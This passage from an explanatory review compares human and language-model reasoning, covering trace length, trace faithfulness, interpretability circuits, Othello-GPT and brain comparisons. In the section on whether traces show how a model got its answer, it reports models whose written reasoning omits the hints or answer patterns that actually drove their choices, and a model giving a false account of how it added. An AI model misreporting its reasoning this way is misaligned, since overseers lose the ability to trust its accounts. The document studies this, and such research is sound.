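where V is the value of stopping with the best answer so far, E is the expected gain from one more step, and κ is what that step costs. A volunteer who has stared at a grid for three minutes without an idea expects little from a fourth, and would like to get on with her day. A model may have learned to treat further steps as promising long after they have stopped helping, or its training may have rewarded longer answers for some other reason. The failed traces fit this account. On the grid puzzles they contained more expressions like "wait" and "actually" than successful traces of similar length, and on the relational problems they repeated themselves more.

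The data have several gaps. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the data compare models that succeeded with models that failed, not successful and failed runs of the same model. The human records don't show which attempts came from the same person. Careful people may both take longer and solve more puzzles, so someone who gave up might not have succeeded by carrying on. About half of the extra human time was associated with extra drawing on the grid, which may not be thinking. The models also rarely succeeded. QwQ-32B, for instance, solved only 20 of the 400 puzzles.

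Results for other tasks were less clear. On everyday inferences the directions were the same, but the human difference could easily be due to chance. On relational problems, successful attempts were longer for both groups when Wang analysed people and models separately. Models showed the opposite pattern only in a joint analysis of the problems both groups shared, on which each model made just five to eight errors. The study also covers only models with downloadable weights, so it doesn't show whether the leading commercial models behave this way.

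Even if the difference is real, it concerns when to stop, which is only one part of how a system thinks. Volunteers paid a large bonus for each solved puzzle might persist as long as the models do without learning a new way to solve puzzles. Wang proposes a complementary experiment that would run the models repeatedly on the same problems with randomly assigned token limits, to test whether extra tokens raise their chance of success.

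### Everyday explanations and invented words

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 made the comparison on new tasks and got different results. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used problems that ask for the best explanation. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. People had to choose whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation. Arthur chose these problems because nothing in their form reveals how hard they are. With syllogisms, a model could learn which patterns are difficult and write more for those without reasoning more.

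In the study, 120 people each did 40 of 160 problems. Long problems take longer to read, and length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with people's times, so Arthur controlled for it first. The remaining correlations with people's times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model but was told to think step by step, had a correlation of 0.20. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from V3, had one of 0.33, and the difference could be due to chance. That makes it hard to attribute the match to the special training that reasoning models receive.

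People and models also found the same problems hard. On problems that at least three quarters of the models got wrong, people were right only 49 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent on problems that at least three quarters of the models got right. Arthur takes this as a sign that the models were reasoning rather than recalling answers from training. The pattern could also arise because some of the official answers are debatable. If people do no better than a coin toss on a problem, it may not have a clear best explanation, and almost any solver would be slow and unreliable on it.

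Arthur's results partly answer Vankov's objection about effort. When GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high effort, its accuracy rose from 54 to 69 per cent on the third of problems people found hardest, but did not improve on the easiest third. Extra reasoning can therefore help even if it makes little difference to average accuracy, as one would expect when most of the problems are easy.

The match almost disappeared with invented words. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) compared people's response times with the number of reasoning tokens used by DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, under two wordings of the instructions. In one experiment, Italian speakers chose which of two invented words, such as "enfi" and "mavinchi", was closer in meaning to a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism). In the other, they chose which of two real words was closer to an invented one.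 These questions have no correct answers, but people's choices follow hints of meaning in parts of words, such as "gl-" in "glitter" and "glow". Only one of the eight correlations was statistically reliable, at 0.28, and the rest lay between −0.10 and 0.23.

With 50 questions per experiment, the study could easily have missed a weak relationship. Still, the contrast with the grid puzzles and sums makes sense if the match comes from the problems. A sum is hard because of the steps it requires, and anyone who solves it has to take some such steps, whereas the difficulty of an invented word depends on the reader. Chen, Loca and colleagues suggest that tokens may be part of the reason, since GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", which is a real Italian ending, but splits "silargloipe" into four meaningless pieces. The result is weaker evidence about reasoning, because people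 answer such questions by intuition and there may be nothing to work out in steps.

### Whether a trace shows how the model got its answer

All these studies use only the length of a trace. The content of a trace is often an incomplete or wrong account of the model's reasoning, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. A model can misdescribe even how it added two numbers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models a series of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on the next question too, and their written reasoning justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic planted hints in questions. When DeepSeek-R1, the model in de Varda's study, used a hint, its trace mentioned it only 39 per cent of the time.

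People also give unreliable reports of their own reasoning, as the shoppers with the identical stockings did. De Varda and colleagues make this comparison in their reply to Hu, and it is fair, because unreliable reports don't show that models can't reason any more than they show that people can't. But a trace that reads like human reasoning is still poor evidence that the model reasoned that way.

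Training experiments raise a deeper doubt about whether the content of a trace matters at all. In *Beyond Semantics* (2026), Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues trained some models on correct traces for finding paths through mazes, and others on traces unrelated to the maze being solved. The second group did about as well, and better on mazes unlike those in training. Rewarding correct answers afterwards made the models more accurate without making their traces any more valid. Trace length was also largely unrelated to how much computation a problem required, which conflicts with the idea that length measures it.

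Subbarao Kambhampati, whose laboratory at Arizona State University did this work, calls traces "mumblings" in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). He compares them to the words people mutter to jog their memory, when the choice of words hardly matters. The article also reports that on some tasks, models did as well with a string of dots in place of a trace. It adds that in several leading open models, between 30 and 60 per cent of the steps had very little effect on the answers to mathematics questions, so removing half of them barely hurt performance.

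The dots probably help because the model runs again for every token, so even a meaningless trace gives it more computation before it answers. This supports de Varda's reply that a trace's length can measure how much computation a problem takes even when its words don't describe that computation. The steps with little effect count against that reply, because the length of a trace padded with them overstates how much computation the answer needed.

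The content of a trace may still matter in some cases. The maze results come from models trained for one narrow task, and a system that can find paths after training on irrelevant text might still need sensible intermediate steps for a long proof. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared about 192,000 traces from 18 models with 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. The models' traces contained the elements found in human reasoning but used them differently. Prompting models to follow the structures of successful traces improved the strongest models' performance on loosely defined problems by up to 9.7 percentage points, which suggests that structure makes a difference.

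Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects much of the criticism. He told Quanta Magazine that some well-known failures came from a quirk in how developers trained older models, and that the model behind the unit-distance proof was "reasoning like a human would". He said anyone can read its chain of thought. But OpenAI released a summary that two people rewrote with the help of another model. The company has kept its models' raw traces private since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. Outside researchers can count these models' reasoning tokens, as Chen, Loca and colleagues did with o4-mini, but they can't delete a step from a trace and see whether the answer changes.

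## What researchers find inside the models

Anyone who has a model's weights can record every number it computes between a question and its answer. No neuroscientist can record a brain's activity this completely. But the numbers are hard to interpret, because there are billions of them and none is labeled.

### Reading a state and changing it

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. The simplest probes, the small programs that detect information in these lists, multiply each number h by a weight w and add up the results:

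score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

A positive score might mean that the subject of the sentence is plural, and a negative score that it is singular. A correct score doesn't show that the model uses this information.

Suppose a model's internal state contained two numbers, both 1 when the subject is plural and −1 when it is singular. Only the first affects the verb, but a probe could read either one and always identify correctly whether the subject is plural. To find out which number affects the verb, a researcher has to change one, leave the other alone and see what the model writes. After "The keys to the cabinet", setting the first to −1 would make the model write "is", while setting the second to −1 would leave the verb as "are". Millière and Buckner connect this method with a theory of causation from the philosophy of science, in which X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would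 change Y while everything else stayed fixed.

Models spread information over thousands of numbers, so researchers often copy a whole pattern of them at once. They run the model on two inputs, replace part of its state in the first run with the same part from the second, and check whether the answer changes as their hypothesis predicts.

Even a successful intervention doesn't settle what a state represents. Millière and Buckner discuss a state in a frog's brain that flies usually trigger but bees sometimes do. If the state just means "fly or bee", the frog is never wrong. To call its response to a bee a mistake, we need a reason to think the state's function is to detect flies. Evolution can supply that reason for the frog, and training may do so for a language model, because training preserves states that help the model predict text.

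### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable substitute made of 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognizable concept. They traced which features led to a particular answer, then tested the result by strengthening or suppressing those features in the original model.

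When the model adds 36 and 59, it runs two processes in parallel. One estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other uses only the last digits and works like a memorized table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, the estimate can be off by up to four without changing the answer.

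When asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the tracing found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations but learned to add separately, as training adjusted its weights, so nothing in particular made the two agree.

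The method is more general than recalling stored answers. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no sum. For instance, it is active when the model predicts that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which amounts to adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Millière and Rathkopf had argued that a model that adds by a general method different from ours would be competent, and Claude 3.5 Haiku comes close to being such a model.

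How much the model's method differs from ours depends on how closely we compare them. People also memorize single-digit sums and have a rough sense of size. In 1991 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man with brain damage who didn't notice that 2 + 2 = 5 was wrong but immediately rejected 2 + 2 = 9. He had apparently lost exact arithmetic but kept approximate arithmetic, so the two are at least partly separate in people as well. But there is no evidence that people find exact sums by combining an estimate with a last digit, and a pupil who carries the 1 uses a different method, so the model and the pupil are weakly equivalent at best.

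### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The same study found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance, as a human poet might. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Because it writes one token at a time, it could have improvised until the end of the line and only then looked for a rhyme.

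These features affected what the model wrote next. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also inserted either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line ending in "light", inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. The same insertion at any other token had no effect.

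This result is good evidence that a system trained to predict the next token can look further ahead. The target word also influenced words in the middle of the line, such as "like", so the model was writing towards it. But this is planning only in a weak sense, since a program that picked a word from a rhyming dictionary and then filled in the line would also be planning. The experiment doesn't show the model giving up a plan because the line was turning out badly, as a poet might.

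The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed the plan. They got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their method also takes as given how the model moves information from one token to another. Some of their edits pushed features well beyond their normal activity. For example, to turn a request for an opposite into a request for a synonym, they had to make the synonym features six times as active as usual. These limits make it risky to generalize about how the model usually works, but they matter less for the addition and rhyme results, because the edits in those experiments changed what the real model wrote.

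### Following variables through a program

Anthropic's researchers had to work backwards from a finished model. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer themselves and watched a procedure develop. Their model read 17-line programs that set letters equal to numbers or to other letters, and then had to give the value of one letter. A short version might read:

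- b = 8
- q = b
- k = 3
- z = q
- What is z?

To answer, one has to go from z to q, from q to b and from b to 8, ignoring k. The experiment used chains of up to four steps.

At first the model learned only that the answer was a number, and got about 12 per cent right. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent because it had learned a shortcut, which was to answer with the number on the first or second line. That number was often correct because long chains tended to start near the top of the program. Much later the model learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy rose above 99.9 per cent.

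To see how, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain, for example from 8 to 5, and copied parts of the resulting state into a run on the original program. If a copied part carried the value, the model should answer 5. From one layer to the next, this worked at places further along the chain. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, passed the value from line to line, and one of them helped with both the second and third steps. The model also kept numbers and letter names in different parts of its state. Swapping only the part for numbers had the predicted effect 92 per cent of the time, and swapping only the part for names did so 87 per cent of the time.

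However, the model kept using its shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the number mostly went straight to the end of the program without passing along the chain. The model used the general procedure when the shortcut would have failed. Neither the test score of 99.9 per cent nor the discovery of the shortcut could have shown, on its own, that the model used both methods.

Variable tracking matters to comparisons with people because critics long held that neural networks couldn't do it properly without built-in machinery for symbols. This network had no such machinery, but it was small, with 37.8 million weights, and learned only one task. It also used a later layer for each further step, so a chain much longer than four steps would presumably need more than its 12 layers, whereas a person with a pencil could follow a chain of any length.

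### Symbols that nobody built in

Seven-month-old babies can learn a simple abstract rule. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues played them sequences in an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", for two minutes. The babies then paid more attention to new syllables in an ABB pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to new syllables in the familiar one. Since the syllables were new in both cases, the babies must have noticed the pattern itself. Marcus took this as evidence that people think with something like the variables of algebra.

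Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B the same kind of task, with arbitrary tokens in place of syllables. Given two complete examples, the model finished a third correctly 95 per cent of the time. It seemed to do so in three stages. Some attention heads identify whether a token has the role of A or B. Others predict which role comes next, and a last group retrieves the token that has that role in the unfinished example.

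The main experiment separated the part a token plays in a pattern from the token itself. "Cat dog cat" follows ABA and "dog cat cat" follows ABB. Both end in "cat", but "cat" is an A in the first and a B in the second. A model that has seen ABA examples should complete "pen hat" with "pen". When Yang and colleagues copied in the output of the relevant heads from a run on ABB examples, the model shifted towards "hat". The token was the same in both runs, so the copied output must have contained the part that "cat" played.

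Whether a network develops such a mechanism depends heavily on its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on this task and measured how often swapping A for B inside the network produced the other rule's answer. The swap almost never did so in networks trained on 200 examples, which also failed on new problems, but it did so every time in networks trained on 100,000 or more.

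A more telling experiment varied how many tokens always played the same part in training. Every network did almost perfectly on new problems of the kind it had trained on. But the swap worked 98 per cent of the time when tokens could play either part, and almost never when each token always played the same one. In the second case, a network could succeed by memorising that "cat" was always an A. Networks trained this way failed when Li and Webb reversed the parts if their vocabulary was only 100 tokens, but not if it was larger. So the networks had reached their answers in different ways, despite nearly identical scores on problems like those in training.

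The design of the network hardly mattered. Similar signs of symbols appeared in transformers without some of their usual features, and even in a simpler kind of network with no attention. The small transformers also used a different method from Llama's for the later stages. If quite different networks develop something like symbols, then finding them in a language model is weak evidence that it is built like a brain. It is better evidence that tasks with enough variety favor this kind of solution, which fits Sripada's argument about convergence. The networks did, however, need much more training than the babies, who learned in two minutes.

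The linguist Tom McCoy, who led the cipher test of GPT-4, also led the broadest study of this kind. Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) relays a Yale newsletter's 9 October announcement of the work. The article doesn't name the study, which is almost certainly *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026). McCoy compared the finding to a pointillist painting, whose dots mean little up close but form a picture from further away.

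The problem it addresses is how a list of numbers can record who did what. If a model just added up its numbers for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", it would get the same total for "dogs chase cats". One solution is to multiply each word by a code for its role before adding. Let "cats" be 2 and "dogs" be 5, and let the code for a subject be (1, 0) and for an object (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, we get:

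- cats chase dogs: 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0, 1) = (2, 5)
- dogs chase cats: 5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (5, 2)

McCoy and colleagues use the same idea with much longer lists. Their formula for a whole structure is

W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where each f stands for a word or other element and each r for its role. The sign ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, and W and b convert the result into the model's own format.

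They then replaced the states that the language model GPT-OSS-20B had computed for its input with the formula's output. The model's scores on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. They could also edit one element at a time. Changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 inside the model should change its answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 98 per cent of the time. They could also move "polite" from the tourists to the economists in a sentence about economists who stopped some polite tourists, without changing the text. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90 per cent.

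Reusable parts with changeable roles are much of what the stricter definitions of reasoning require. But a true symbol system would respond correctly to every edit, and GPT-OSS didn't. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks only approximate symbols. In a separate experiment that supports this, they trained a program to reconstruct sentences from a model's internal state at the final full stop. For one layer of GPT-OSS, the program reconstructed 71 per cent of complex sentences exactly from the real states and 96 per cent from the tidier versions produced by the formula.

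The method requires researchers to guess the roles in advance, and a formula that fits doesn't explain how the network produces the states. Orderly structure inside a network also doesn't guarantee that it will handle new combinations. McCoy and colleagues cite networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject and often failed when it was an object. They also say that their results don't support strong claims about human cognition.

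### General procedures alongside local ones

To complete the argument "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are", a language model must answer C, even though B appears in both premises. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) reports that models have a circuit that suppresses the repeated B while other attention heads pass on C. When the arguments used letters instead of words, the circuit was both necessary and sufficient for the task, and similar circuits appeared in models of different sizes and designs.

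With ordinary words, the circuit still operates, but associations from training can push the model towards a believable conclusion. This gives a mechanism for the content effects that Lampinen and colleagues found in models' answers. Rules and associations can both contribute to the same answer, so it can be a mistake to ask which of the two the model reasons by. People show content effects too, but nobody knows whether theirs come from a similar conflict between two processes.

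Lindsey and colleagues found both multi-step reasoning and a shortcut when Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step did affect the answer. But the Dallas features also had a more direct link to "Austin" that skipped Texas.

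The best-known case concerns the board game Othello, in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over any opposing discs they trap in a line. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on millions of games written as lists of moves. Its only task was to predict legal moves, and it was never given the rules or a picture of the board. Even so, the researchers could use probes to read from its internal state whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate of under 2 per cent. When they changed the colour of a disc in this internal representation of the board, the model predicted moves that were legal in the changed position. This worked even for positions that no real game could reach, so the model can't have been recalling games.

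Those probes had to be fairly complicated. A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the simplest kind worked well when trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black. The model represented the board relative to whose turn it was. A probe based on human categories can therefore miss information in a model or make its representation look more complicated than it is.

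Othello-GPT tracks the board, but it doesn't seem to do so the way a person would. In 2024 a group that included Adam Karvonen and Can Rager studied how it updates its internal board and found many small rules, each covering a move to one square when certain nearby squares are occupied. A person learns one rule about trapped discs and applies it everywhere. On the ordinary board, enough local rules can give nearly the same results as the general one. On a 100-square board, someone who knew Othello could start playing at once, but rules tied to particular squares would be of little use.

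The model does have an internal model of the board, which refutes the claim that a system trained on sequences can learn only which items tend to follow which. But this doesn't show that the system has learned the rule that determines how the board changes.

### Comparisons with brain activity

Brain comparisons try to look inside both the model and a person, whereas all these studies look only inside the model. Volunteers read or listen to sentences while a scanner or implanted electrodes record their brain activity, and a language model processes the same sentences. For each place in the brain, researchers then look for weights that predict the recorded activity from the model's internal state, using the same kind of formula as a simple probe. They test the formula on sentences they had set aside and measure how closely its predictions match the recordings.

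In 2018 Shailee Jain and Alexander Huth found that a network that took earlier words into account predicted brain activity better than one that treated each word separately. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models. In two of their datasets, the best model predicted nearly all the variation that any model could be expected to predict, given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better. Many people took this as a sign that brains and models do similar things with language.

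The success of untrained models, whose weights are random, should have raised suspicion. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the datasets from Schrimpf's study and found two problems. The first was how researchers had chosen the test sentences. Brain signals change slowly, so recordings made a few seconds apart look alike. When test sentences are chosen at random, most have close neighbours in time among the sentences used to fit the prediction weights. A simple predictor that encoded only closeness in time did better than the language models.

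The other problem remained when they tested on separate stretches of text. In the dataset they examined most closely, a sentence's length and its position in the passage accounted for everything the untrained model had predicted. Those two properties and the meanings of individual words together accounted for most of what a trained model predicted. That left only a small part for the use of context, which is what makes language models impressive. The reanalysis shows that a high score can come from properties that almost any description of the text would share. It doesn't show that every match between models and brains is trivial, and a small remainder may still be important.

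A stronger kind of test uses a model to choose new sentences. In 2024, Greta Tuckute and colleagues picked sentences that their model predicted would cause unusually high or low activity in the brain's language areas. The sentences had those effects in new participants, which a bad control in the original data couldn't easily explain. The result shows that the model's states contain information about what drives activity in these areas, such as how unusual a sentence is, but not that the areas compute it in the same way as the model.

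Comparing a model with a brain has the same weakness as using a probe. It can show that the two systems contain related information, but researchers can't copy a state from the model into a person and see whether she finishes a sentence differently.

McCoy and colleagues raise the possibility of linking the two lines of research. Their formula fits language models, and language models fit brains, so the formula might fit brains as well. They call for direct tests, which are needed because a fit doesn't automatically carry over. If A correlates with B at 0.7 and B with C at 0.7, the correlation between A and C could be as low as

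0.7 × 0.7 − √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02

which is practically no relationship. The part of the model that the formula captures might not be the part that matches the brain.

The greater obstacle is that researchers know little about the corresponding circuits in people. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a tiny worm with 302 nerve cells, but they still can't fully explain the worm's behaviour from the diagram. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells. Researchers can say which regions are active when people add, and what happens when a stroke damages those regions, but not which cells hold a carried 1. The most complete accounts of AI models cover either small networks with a single task or very simple problems, and outsiders can't look inside the strongest commercial models.

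A claim that a model and a person share a mechanism usually compares a circuit in the model with the person's behaviour. Yang and colleagues can point to the attention heads in Llama that identify which token is an A. For the babies who heard "ga ti ga", the evidence is how long they paid attention, which shows that they noticed the pattern but almost nothing about how they did so.
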